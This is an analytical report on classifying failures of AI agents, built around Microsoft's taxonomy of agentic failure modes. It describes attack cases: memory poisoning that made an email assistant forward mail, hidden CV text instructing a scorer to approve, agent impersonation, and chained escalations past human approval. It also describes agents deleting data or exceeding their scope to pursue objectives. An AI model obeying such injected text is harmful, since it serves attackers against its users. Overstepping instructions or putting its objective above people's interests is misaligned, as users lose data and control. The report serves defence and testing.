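# Which failures of AI agents are specific to agents, and how to scope a catalogue of them

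## What a failure mode, a base model and an agent are

An AI agent is a generative model, usually a large language model, inside a system that lets it act. The system gives the model tools such as a web browser or a database connection, may keep notes for it between sessions, and limits what it can read or change. Inherited failures also occur when the same model only answers questions in a chat window. Amplified failures are inherited failures that become more likely or more harmful once the model can act. Agent-specific failures cannot happen without the surrounding system. Anyone who tests, repairs or regulates agents has to tell these apart, which can be hard even in simple cases.

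One of the short fictional examples in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) involves an agent that manages a database. A user discussing one user record in a table tells the agent to "get rid of it", meaning the record, and the agent deletes the whole table. Bryan, Severi and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses. For the catalogue, they drew on their own testing, review by other teams in the company and interviews with outside developers, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

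The failure could be attributed to the model, the permissions or the lack of a confirmation step. Bryan and colleagues file the case under "misinterpretation of instructions", which attributes it mainly to the model. It would also fit their heading "excessive agency", which covers agents that go beyond what people expect of them because their designers scoped them too loosely. Their example is a personnel agent that dismisses an employee when a manager has only asked for advice. "Incorrect permissions" is a weaker fit despite its name, because that entry concerns an attacker who exploits access wider than the user's own. A missing confirmation step has no heading of its own, and the nearest entry is about approval requests that tell the user too little.

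The answer determines who fixes the problem. The company that trained the model handles the misreading, whoever deployed the agent handles its power to delete tables, and the interface designer handles the confirmation. The answer also determines what to test. A tester can measure misreading without a database, by showing the model a conversation and asking what "it" refers to, but the other two defects appear only in the assembled system. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) similarly says that evaluating the model alone will not reveal attacks that build up over a session. Finally, it affects how failures are counted. One deleted table could be counted as an error of language understanding, an access-control defect or a design flaw, and a careless catalogue could count it under all three.

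### Failure modes, causes and effects

Reliability engineers distinguish a failure from its mode, cause and effect. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure as the loss of ability to perform as required. A failure mode is the way the failure occurs. Electropedia's examples include "does not open" for a valve and, for software, timeout logic that expires too early. The failure cause is the set of circumstances that leads to the failure, and it can originate anywhere from specification to maintenance (Electropedia, *failure cause*, 2024). The failure effect is the consequence, within the failed item or beyond its boundary (Electropedia, *failure effect*, 2015). For example, rust may be the cause, a valve that stays shut the mode, and a cold building the effect.

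Engineers use these words in failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure for establishing how items or processes might fail to perform their function, so that they can decide on a remedy (IEC, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*, 2018). The analyst divides the item into elements and writes down what each element has to do, then how it could fail to do it, the existing controls, the local and final effects, and the causes. SIST's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the Slovenian edition of the same standard, lists these steps in this order and extends the method to software, human action and the interfaces between them.

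Bryan and colleagues describe their work as a failure mode and effects analysis, so it is fair to apply that procedure to the database case. A rough result is below. The causes listed are guesses, because the scenario gives few details.

| Element | What it has to do | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Work out what the user refers to | Picks the table instead of the record | A call to delete the table | An ambiguous "it", and no habit of asking back |
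| Permissions | Keep the agent within its task | Allow a deletion far larger than the task | The call reaches the database | Broad access, granted at set-up for convenience |
| Confirmation step | Catch costly mistakes in time | Absent | Nobody checks the call | A designer who assumed clear instructions |
| Agent as a whole | Do what the user wants | Deletes more than the user meant | All records in the table are lost | The three defects above, in combination |

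"Misinterpretation of instructions" is a failure mode of the model and a failure cause of the agent. "Incorrect permissions" is also a cause, and it originates in design. A list that includes such entries as failure modes mixes causes with failure modes, so the same event can correctly be filed under several entries.

Effects are an even worse guide to classification. In another scenario from Bryan and colleagues, an agent that has to add new entries to a database finds that storage is nearly full and deletes all the existing entries to make room. The data are lost, as in the first case, but this time the cause is that the agent put its objective ahead of the database's purpose, not that anyone misunderstood anything.

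Modes, causes and effects can also be separated in real systems. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug-related issues and code changes from 40 open-source agent projects, sampled 385, and coded each for the type of fault, the visible symptom and the root cause. For instance, an agent repeating the same steps is a symptom, and a wrongly set stopping condition may be its root cause. The most common root causes were mundane: mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the agent relies on (21.9%). These shares describe what developers report and fix in public, and 234 of the 385 faults came from frameworks for building agents. An agent's misunderstanding of a pronoun would seldom lead to a code fix in a framework, so the figures don't measure how often agents delete the wrong thing.

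### From fault to failure

What the table above leaves out is how one element's failure turns into another's. The link comes from a 2004 paper on dependable computing by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A system, in their terms, is anything that interacts with other things across a boundary, and each of its components is a system in turn, down to whatever level the analyst cares about. They then define three words:

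- A failure is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never reach the outside.
- A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. It can lie dormant until some input activates it.

In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie writes that a fault produces an error by activation, the error produces a failure by propagation, and the failure produces a new fault by causation. The last step makes this a chain because, as Avižienis and colleagues write, a component's failure causes a fault in the system that contains it.

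In the database case, if the system is the model alone, the fault is a tendency, acquired in training, to resolve "it" too broadly. The fault is dormant in most conversations. The user's sentence activates it and causes an error, which is the wrong target in the model's internal state. The error propagates to the output when the model issues a call to delete the table. The model has failed at that point, even though no data has been deleted.

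For the agent that contains the model, the same event is a fault. The wrong call is an error in the agent's state, held in the harness, the software that prompts the model and runs its tool calls. A permission check or a confirmation prompt, which Avižienis and colleagues would call protective redundancy, could still stop the call there. In this case nothing does, so the database carries out the deletion and the agent fails. The agent's failure is in turn a fault in the company's record-keeping, where last night's backup may restore the deleted data.

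So which part failed depends on where one draws the boundary, and a boundary drawn around the whole agent contains more than one fault. The broad permission and the missing confirmation were already there, dormant until a wrong call arrived. Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out to stem from several faults that existed together.

Removing any one of them might have saved the table, but some remedies are better than others. A better model will still misread someone eventually. Limiting the agent's permission to single records would also block users who do want to delete a table. A confirmation prompt has to be worded clearly, since "Get rid of it?" repeats the ambiguity and invites a yes. Microsoft now recommends that approval prompts summarise the underlying tool call, without relying on the agent's own description of it, and that approval requirements grow stricter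 as actions become harder to reverse. Under that rule, the user would have seen the words "delete table" before the agent deleted anything.

Sources disagree on what "fault" means. Electropedia defines a failure as an event that results in a fault, which is the broken state the item is left in. In the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues, the fault comes before the failure. From here on, "fault" means a cause, as in that paper.

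People can also dispute whether there was a failure at all. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, so a system may follow its written specification exactly and still fail. They accept that this can make failures subjective. The problem is common with agents because the specification is often a single sentence from the user. Both deletions fit the instruction "Get rid of it", and one is wrong only because the user didn't intend it.

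### Two senses of "base model"

Here, "base model" means the trained model on which an agent runs, before anyone adds tools, memory or a control loop. Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers use example answers, human ratings and other feedback to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Many researchers use "base model" only for the product of pretraining, but a wider sense that includes post-training is more useful for comparing agents with the models inside them. "Pretrained model" can refer to the product of pretraining alone.

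The difference matters because deciding whether an agent inherited a failure requires a model to compare it with. A pretrained model given the words "get rid of it" may just continue the text, perhaps with another line of dialogue. It has no settled habit of carrying out requests, so it can hardly fail at carrying one out. If we compared agents with a pretrained model, almost every agent failure would look new.

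Refusal is a clearer example. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refrain from carrying them out when they have tools. Models learn to refuse largely through post-training, so a model that has only been pretrained would have little refusal to lose. All five models in the study are therefore instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them to follow instructions.

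The drawback of the wider sense is that chat may be a less neutral baseline than it appears. Developers now post-train many models on tool use, and behaviour learned that way may carry over into chat.

### From chat to several agents

The agentic layer is everything developers add to the base model so that it can act: the harness, tools, memory, permissions, other agents and human approval steps. The easiest way to see what each part contributes is to add them one at a time.

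In plain chat, a model takes in text and returns text. If it misreads a request, it writes a wrong sentence, or at worst a wrong database command that the user would have to copy and run. Mistakes of fact, bias and misunderstanding already occur in chat, but they affect the world only through a person who reads the answer and acts on it.

With retrieval, the system searches a store of documents and places the passages it finds next to the user's question, so people other than the user can now write text that the model reads. Bryan and colleagues imagine an assistant for performance reviews that draws on colleagues' feedback, and an employee who plants praise for himself in the store. A document can also contain instructions, which the model may follow as if its user had given them. This is usually called indirect prompt injection (Microsoft calls it XPIA). It can happen even if the model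 has no tools, although an attacker can do less with a system that only answers questions.

A single tool call turns a model's output into an action. The harness describes the available tools to the model, the model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments instead of prose, and the harness runs the call. Permissions over actions and approval steps begin to matter at this point. In a laboratory scenario from Bryan and colleagues, the agent heats the material itself, so an invented melting point, which in chat would be a false statement, damages the equipment. The deleted table also belongs at this step, because deleting it takes one model and one call.

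A loop feeds the result of each call back to the model, which then chooses the next action, until the model or the harness stops. Earlier outputs therefore shape later inputs. Shah and colleagues mention agents that misread the output of their tools, work from an outdated picture of the file system, or never finish. A sequence of steps can also do harm that no single step would do. In its exercises against deployed agents, Microsoft found that testers could get past human approval with chains of small escalations that called for review as a whole, although no single step clearly did.

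Lasting memory carries material from one session into the next, so a bad instruction can affect tasks that arrive later. Bryan and colleagues tested this on an email assistant they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with tools for reading and writing its own memory. One hostile email planted an instruction to forward certain correspondence to an outsider. The attack succeeded on four of ten later emails on the relevant subject. On the other six, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory before every reply, and the success rate rose above 80%. Ten emails is a very small test, so the exact rates are not reliable, but an increase is what we would expect if the attack works through memory. It came from an instruction that many developers would have added as an improvement, without any change to the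 model.

Systems with several agents add messages between models, which raise questions of identity and trust. Bryan and colleagues describe two cases. In one, an intruder takes the name of an existing security agent and receives its work. In the other, someone adds ten agents, all instructed to vote the same way, to a system that decides by vote. Neither failure can occur with an agent working alone. In the 2026 version, Microsoft added a related failure, in which a compromised agent claims permissions it does not have and the agent that assigns tasks believes it. Such failures can also happen without an attacker. As agents pass data along, the label that marks it as classified can get lost, and the last agent then shows the data to a user who has no right to see it.

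These parts are separable, and each brings failures that the system did not have before. Real products do not add them in this order, though. A chat assistant may remember its users for months but be unable to act, and retrieval is often itself a tool call.

### Where an agent begins

There is no agreement on which of these systems is the first to count as an agent. Bryan and colleagues started from a World Economic Forum definition, "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". They found that it covered everything from a single agent following fixed steps to groups of agents that respond to events with wide latitude. So they broke it down into five capabilities: autonomy, observing the environment, acting on it, memory, and collaboration with other agents. They say most agentic systems have some or all of these, which leaves open how few a system can have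 and still count as an agent.

Shah and colleagues define agentic systems more narrowly, as systems that reason over several steps, keep internal state across interactions and act on an external environment. Even specialists found the category hard to apply at first. When two annotators independently judged which of 47 candidate software projects belonged in the study, their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.83 only after they resolved their disagreements and refined the criteria.

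At the other end, Gupta and colleagues use "agent" to mean an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model with a set of tools, free to answer in prose or with a tool call. Their agent has no planner, scratchpad, memory or orchestration. With so little around the model, any gap between its behaviour in chat and with tools must come from the tools or from the changes in wording that go with them. Under ordinary prompting, models made unsafe tool calls for 10 to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model.

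Whether that is a failure of agents depends on the definition. Under the one Gupta and colleagues chose, it is, and it first appears when a model becomes an agent. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, the same set-up is a chat model with function calling, because it does not yet reason over several steps or keep state. The failure then appears before a model becomes an agent, and agents inherit it. The classification of the deleted table depends on the definition in the same way.

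Whether indirect prompt injection is specific to agents depends on a different part of the definition. If reading retrieved documents counts as observing an environment, an assistant that answers questions from a company's files might just qualify as an agent, and injection would look specific to agents. If an agent must be able to act, injection existed before agents did, and Bryan and colleagues class it among the existing failures.

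Calling a failure specific to agents is therefore not very informative unless we also name the part of the agentic layer that the failure requires. Deleting the table requires a tool that can delete. Hijacking the email assistant requires a memory that outlasts the hostile message and a tool that sends mail. Both statements are true under any definition of "agent".

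## What it means for a failure to be specific to agents

Naming the part of the agentic layer that a failure requires doesn't settle what "new with agents" means. People use the phrase for at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The failure is impossible without some part of the agentic layer. Impersonating a security agent, for example, requires agents that pass work to each other.
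- Nobody had observed the failure before agents. Bryan and colleagues imagine an organisation that hands its bookkeeping to an agent, loses access when the supplier goes out of business, and has nobody left who can produce the accounts.
- The failure has an old cause, but the agentic layer makes it more likely or more harmful. In another of their scenarios, a user keeps voicing misogynistic views, the agent stores them in its memory, and over time it begins to promote them back to the user.
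- The failure has an old cause but a new kind of effect. The invented melting point that damaged laboratory equipment is an example.

Only the claim of impossibility makes a failure agent-specific in the sense used here.

A failure that is impossible without the layer may still have been observed before agents, because some parts of the layer are older than agents. Memory poisoning, the kind of attack that hijacked the email assistant, requires a memory, but Bryan and colleagues list it as an existing failure and note that a few AI systems already had memories. Conversely, the bookkeeping failure does not need an agent, since an organisation whose clerk copied every entry from a chatbot could forget its own procedures just as thoroughly. Whether anyone had seen that failure before agents depends on the historical record, and one old example would change the answer.

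The claims about old causes don't imply the others either. Misogynistic replies are already well known in chat, and adding a memory only gives the user more of the same kind of text. The model may invent melting points as often in the laboratory as in chat, so a failure can have a new kind of effect without becoming more frequent. Impersonation between agents has no earlier version in chat for the layer to amplify.

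Whether an agent's failure has a new kind of effect depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An agent that acts on a wrong melting point could set a furnace incorrectly and cause damage, but so could a technician who read the same figure in a chat window. If the boundary encloses only the AI system, the effect is new, because the system now heats a furnace instead of producing a sentence. If it encloses the whole laboratory, the damage is the same, and the only difference is that there is no longer a technician who might have noticed the error. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, uses the narrower boundary, in which manipulating a prompt used to produce incorrect text and now causes incorrect actions. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the loss of the human check. They argue that people can usually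 check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices.

Calling a failure "new" also requires a baseline. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists indirect prompt injection among the "novel risks" in its January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, while Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft class it as existing. The two classifications are compatible because NIST compares agents with ordinary software, and the Microsoft team compares them with generative AI that is not agentic. NIST separately asks about risks unique to systems of several agents, for which the baseline is a single agent.

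### Taking away a part and changing the model

Two experiments help to separate these claims: the removal test and the substitution test. Researchers already do both, but the names are this report's own.

In a removal test, the tester takes away one part of the agentic layer, keeps the model and the task, and runs the same cases again. Suppose the tester removes the database agent's tool for deleting tables. The table survives, so the tool was necessary for the loss. But the model may still decide that "it" means the table and write the wrong command in its reply, in which case the misreading doesn't depend on the tool. The tester therefore has to say before running the test whether the failure is the loss or the misreading, or the same result will support opposite classifications.

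Removing a part of an agent rarely isolates that part's effect. Taking away a tool also takes its description out of the prompt, so the model reads different text as well as losing an ability. A tester cannot remove the loop at all if the task takes several steps. Redundant tools cause a subtler problem. An agent with both a database tool and a general command line can delete the table through either, so a tester who removes them one at a time will still see the failure and wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. The only remedy is to remove parts in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

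One failure can also hide another. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) compares one model's failures with and without helper roles that correct its calls and summarise its history. With the helper roles, failures from overlong context disappeared, while the share of failures due to reasoning and planning errors rose from 26.4% to 34.2%. The paper's explanation is that mechanical failures had been masking the reasoning errors. However, the total number of failures fell, which could have raised that share on its own.

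A substitution test changes the model and keeps the agentic layer the same. If the failure occurs with every model, the layer is more likely the source, and if it occurs with only some, the model contributes. *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses a design of this kind, with 1,184 failed runs of coding agents built from seven models and three harnesses. A study with one model in one harness could not separate the model's influence from the harness's.

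Some of the clearest variation between models comes from *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026). It summarises a test in which 27 models with access to tools read hostile text that presented an unauthorised action as something the user's task required. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. One model never attempted it and two always did. The attempts took place in a sandbox, which blocked any real harm. The gap between the groups has no confidence interval, and both groups contain models with high rates. Still, a range from never to always is strong evidence that the choice of model matters to this failure.

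Today's language models have similar designs and learn from overlapping text, so a failure that persists across every model may come from a weakness they share rather than a defect in the layer around them.

Both tests differ from automated failure attribution, the subject of *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Attribution there means finding, in the transcript of a failed run, the earliest step whose error caused the failure and the agent that took it. "Step 12, by the payments agent" would be a complete answer, but it would leave unclear whether the agent's model or its permissions were to blame.

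### Who could repair it

A third test is to ask what change would prevent the failure and who could make it. This is often the most useful test in practice, because companies that deploy agents usually rent the model and cannot retrain it. They have to fix the failure in the layer, wherever the cause lies.

Mellafe Zuvic built a check that sits between the model and its tools. Before a call runs, ordinary code compares the call's details, such as the account to be paid, with a list that the operator wrote and the model cannot change. The check blocked all 48 calls designed to evade it. Over 40 rounds, it also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. The payments were simulated and the budget was small, so this is evidence only that the check works against these attacks.

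The permission check blocks a payment to any account that is not on the list, whatever led the model to attempt it. Hostile text in an email may have misled the model, or someone may have planted a hidden trigger in its weights during training. Stopping a failure with a permission check therefore does not show that the lack of one caused it.

A change to the model can also compensate for a defect in the layer. If a database agent has no confirmation step, for example, its developer could train the model to ask before it deletes anything. The layer would still lack the step, so the failure would return if someone later swapped in a model that hasn't been trained to ask.

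### How much does the layer add?

Even with clean tests, there may be no single answer to how much of a failure is due to the agentic layer. The failure rates below are invented, and both models attempt the same tasks in chat and as agents.

| Model | Rate in chat | Rate as an agent | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| Stronger | 2% | 8% | 6 points | 4 |

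In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Measured in percentage points, model and layer interact strongly here, since the layer adds five times as many failures to the weaker model as to the stronger one. Measured as a ratio of failure rates, they don't interact, because the layer multiplies both rates by four. Many statistical models use odds, the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. The layer multiplies the weaker model's odds by 6 and the stronger model's by about 4.3, which is a milder interaction. The ratios of success rates also differ, since the weaker model loses a third of its successes when it becomes an agent and the stronger one loses about 6%.

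All of these measures are valid. Somebody deciding whether to deploy an agent on 1,000 tasks should look at the difference, which is 300 extra failures with one model and 60 with the other. A researcher who suspects that the layer gives every kind of error more chances to occur would find the ratio more natural. Anyone who reports that model and layer interact, or that they don't, has to name the scale.

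The same figures show why it is misleading to assign each cause a share of the blame. The weaker model, run as an agent, fails 40% of the time. Removing the layer cuts that rate by 30 points, or three quarters of the failures. Substituting the stronger model cuts it by 32 points, or four fifths. These shares add up to 155% because many failures need both a weak model and the layer, so either change would prevent them. Such failures must make up at least 22 of the 40 points, provided that neither change causes new failures.

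A comparison that changes both the model and whether it runs as an agent or in chat can reverse the apparent effect of running a model as an agent. The stronger model fails less often as an agent (8%) than the weaker model does in chat (10%). Someone who compared a firm's new agent with its old chatbot might therefore conclude that tools and memory make a model safer.

This calculation needs a failure rate for chat, which agent-specific failures don't have. A rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. A single model in a chat window has no other agents to work with, so it has no opportunity to hand work to an impostor, and its rate for that failure is undefined rather than 0%. Entering zero would make the difference equal to the agent's whole failure rate and the ratio infinite, which would put every agent-specific failure, however rare, at the top of a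 ranking of amplified failures.

Comparing agents with other agents is better than devising a substitute test for a chat model. Bryan and colleagues recommend giving every agent a unique identifier, and a tester can measure how often impersonation succeeds with and without identifiers, and with different models in the same system. A tester could instead describe two agents with the same name to a chat model and ask which should receive the work. That judgement may well matter, but no work is handed over when the model gets it wrong, so the test measures a different failure.

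### The case of indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Until then, people had mostly assumed that attackers would type into a language model directly. Greshake and colleagues instead used retrieved text to attack Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and applications of their own.

Prompt injection does not require an agent, because it can also affect a model that has no tools for taking actions. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. For the attack to succeed, the model only has to return a favourable verdict.

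Indirect prompt injection can also happen without retrieval. Greshake and colleagues mention users who copy a passage containing an injected instruction from a hostile website and paste it into ChatGPT. This is still indirect injection, even though the user pastes the text, because the user neither wrote the instruction nor meant to give it, and the term was introduced to describe attacks by third parties. Injection is therefore possible in plain chat, which makes it an inherited failure under the definitions used here. The agentic layer amplifies it by bringing in far more text from strangers and by letting the model act on what it reads.

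Removing the untrusted text does stop injection, and so would using a model that reliably told data from instructions. Such a model could read the same mailbox with the same tools, and the hidden instruction would have no effect. Injection therefore requires both untrusted text and a model that obeys it. Because removing either one prevents every case, either could be given all of the blame, and no experiment can divide it between them, much as no measurement can show how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

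But the argument relies on an imaginary model, and some researchers doubt that such a model could do an agent's work. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that messages from third parties, memories and skills (stored guidance that an agent loads for a task) all contain instructions by design, so a defence that strictly separated data from instructions would stop the agent from doing its work.

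Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a homely example. A user tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe says to bake at 350°F. That is an instruction from a source with no authority over the agent, and the agent should follow it. An instruction in outside material is thus necessary for injection but not sufficient. Their definition has two conditions, which must hold together:

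- the instructions behind an action came from some source *s* that is not in *S*, the set of authenticated sources;
- *H* = 0, where *H* is 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it does not.

Baking meets the first condition but not the second, so it is not an injection. An email that tells a summarising agent to send out all the customer data meets both. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. Paying serves the task, so *H* = 1 and their formal condition for source authorisation allows the action. But they call it a violation, on the ground that only the user should choose the card. The formula leaves out a judgement about which choices the user has delegated.

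To be immune to injection, a model would have to make that judgement reliably, which takes much more than telling data from instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares separating data from instructions to the protections that stop a computer from executing received data as code, and expects separation to prevent many injections. But false data could still misdirect an agent that ignored every outside instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that disguise false data as trusted data, and found them effective against models alone as well as against complete agents. The vulnerability to these attacks is therefore also at least partly inherited from the model.

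Substitution tests with real models can only show how much the failure rate changes. The model in Mellafe Zuvic's summary that never attempted the unauthorised action resisted one set of attacks. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the model can generally tell whose instructions to follow.

### The confused deputy

A similar problem arose in computer security long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the file of billing records. When a user named that file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

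Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the company added the permission, which was reasonable on its own. The compiler could not check for sensitive file names, because nobody could list them all in advance.

A removal test would identify the change of permissions as the cause of the failure. Removing the permission would protect the billing file, but it would also stop the statistics. Hardy favours a lasting repair that keeps both functions by changing how authority is passed. It uses capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The company gives the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. A user with no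 right to write to the billing file has no token for it to supply.

An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its user's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences. First, an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Second, its authority passes through a chain of people, services and other agents. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's user made an explicit request. In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices. One message contains a request for a payment, and the agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment service receives valid credentials and makes the payment, and it has no way to check where the request came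 from.

David C thinks the important difference is in how the problem can be fixed. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query, by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends limiting the harm. He passes on the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

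That repair in the layer compensates for a weakness in the model, but it works only when the harm requires a permission that the attacker lacks. It would stop the payment but would not help with the planted CV, because the recruitment system is meant to approve candidates, and a permission check cannot distinguish a deserved approval from one obtained by hidden text. Mellafe Zuvic's check has the same limit, because it covers tool calls but not what the model tells its user.

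Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where a legitimate user gets something through the agent that they couldn't access alone. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them using its own access to the personnel database. Hardy's compiler fits this definition because the user typed the name of the file. Most injections don't fit it, because the user is the victim and the request comes from someone else.

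On either definition, the confused deputy is specific to agents when the baseline is a chat model, because a model without permissions has no authority to misuse. It is not specific to agents when the baseline is ordinary software, which has had the same failure for nearly fifty years.

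## How Microsoft separated novel from existing failures

In their April 2025 catalogue, Bryan and colleagues labelled 10 failure modes "novel" and 17 "existing", using non-agentic generative AI as the baseline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the catalogue, so their work has had some influence outside Microsoft. Microsoft revised the catalogue in June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents.

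### How the team built the catalogue

To build the catalogue, Microsoft's team tried to make existing systems fail and internally reviewed their code and threat models, which set out who might attack a system and how. It also read published research and interviewed researchers about designs still in development.

As a result, the catalogue covers systems that existed in 2025 and systems the team expected. Bryan and colleagues don't mark which failures they had seen happen and which they predicted. Every entry includes a short invented scenario, but only the one on memory poisoning includes an experiment. Microsoft later described this first version as largely forward-looking.

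The full grid is below, with some of the names in plainer words.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Harmful text between agents; unfair allocation among users; organizational knowledge loss; putting the objective before people's safety | Agent compromise; agent impersonation; agent injection (adding a hostile agent); multi-agent jailbreaks; agent flow manipulation; tampering with the process that creates new agents |
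| Existing | Hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions; bias amplification; agents that pass for human users; parasocial relationships; consent requests that explain too little; insufficient transparency and accountability | Memory poisoning and theft; knowledge base poisoning; indirect prompt injection; bypass of human approval; compromised tools; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; loss of data provenance |

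Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures typically harm users or society. Most of the security entries involve an attacker, but excessive agency and loss of data provenance can occur without one. The agent that dismissed an employee therefore counts as a security failure, even though it harmed a person.

Bryan and colleagues also list eight effects, such as loss of service and harm to the user. These do little to separate the entries, since all six novel security failures share the same six. The failures differ mainly in how the attacker gets in. An attacker can change an agent that is already in the system, add a hostile one, give it the name of a trusted one, tamper with the process that creates new agents, or disturb the order in which agents work. In a multi-agent jailbreak, the agents' own messages produce the text that defeats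 the safeguards, so it never passes through a filter on the user's input. The main impact of that failure is agent compromise, which is another entry in the same cell of the grid. Knowledge loss is also listed as both an effect and a failure mode.

### What "novel" means in the definition

Bryan and colleagues define a novel failure as one that is unique to agentic AI and that nobody has observed in generative AI without agents. A novel failure should therefore have to meet both conditions, the first about what can happen and the second about what has been observed. But in the next sentence they write that novel failures "include" those that could occur only with agents, which suggests that some novel failures could also occur without them.

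The definition of "existing" has a similar problem. In the paper, existing failures are "observable" in other AI systems, but Microsoft wrote in its announcement of the taxonomy that people have observed them. A failure that could happen with a chatbot but has never been reported isn't novel, because it isn't unique to agents. It is existing under the paper's wording, but neither novel nor existing under the announcement's.

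The loss of bookkeeping knowledge may be such a case, since a company that relied on a chatbot could take years to notice what it had forgotten.

### Which old failures get in

Agents inherit all the weaknesses of the models they run on, and a full list would be very long. Bryan and colleagues therefore leave out an inherited failure unless the agentic setting "adds a new element to the failure mode". They state this rule under the limitations of their analysis and don't define "new element".

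The entries themselves give some idea of what they had in mind. Each existing failure has a short explanation of why agents increase the risk. Sorting the 17 explanations gives the following result, if a larger attack surface counts as greater likelihood:

| Stated ground | Entries |
|---|---|
| Greater impact only | 6 |
| Greater likelihood only | 3 |
| Both | 7 |
| Neither stated directly | 1 |

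Only the entry on insufficient transparency and accountability has neither ground. Its explanation is that agents will make decisions that somebody has to answer for.

Hallucination is one of the six entries included only because their impact is greater in agents. The stated reason is that people give agents more autonomy and trust, so a false statement can do more damage, especially when no human reviews the decision. The explanation for misinterpretation of instructions has the same wording except for the name of the failure. The same reasoning would apply to almost any weakness of a model. For example, arithmetic errors also do more damage when an agent pays invoices, yet the catalogue has no entry for them.

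If greater impact is enough to include a failure, the rule excludes very little in principle, yet the team did leave some failures out. The catalogue has no entry for an offensive answer to a user, for example, and it includes harmful text only when agents exchange it. The rule as written does not explain why harmful text had to occur in a new way to be included, while hallucination only had to have more serious consequences.

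A stricter reading would include an inherited failure only if some part of the agentic layer changes how it unfolds. Bias amplification would qualify, because the agent's memory stores a user's prejudices and brings them back in later sessions. Hallucination might also qualify, though for a reason its entry does not mention. Syed and colleagues point out that a hallucination can become an incorrect tool call and then influence later steps. In that case the loop does more than raise the stakes, because the agent keeps working from its own mistake.

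### Testing the labels

"Novel" and "existing" mean different things in different entries. The third column of the table below gives the meaning that best fits each label. The last column contains predictions, since nobody has run these removal tests.

| Entry | Label | Sense that fits the label | If the relevant part were taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Existing | Seen before agents | Without a memory, nothing is left to poison |
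| Loss of data provenance | Existing | Seen before agents | Without a handover of data, the classification label cannot get lost on the way |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Novel | Not seen before agents | A chatbot could still cause it |
| Harmful text between agents | Novel | Impossible without several agents | The model may still write the text |
| Unfair allocation among users | Novel | Old cause, new kind of effect | The model may still be biased |
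| Hallucination | Existing | Old cause, greater harm | The model still makes false statements |

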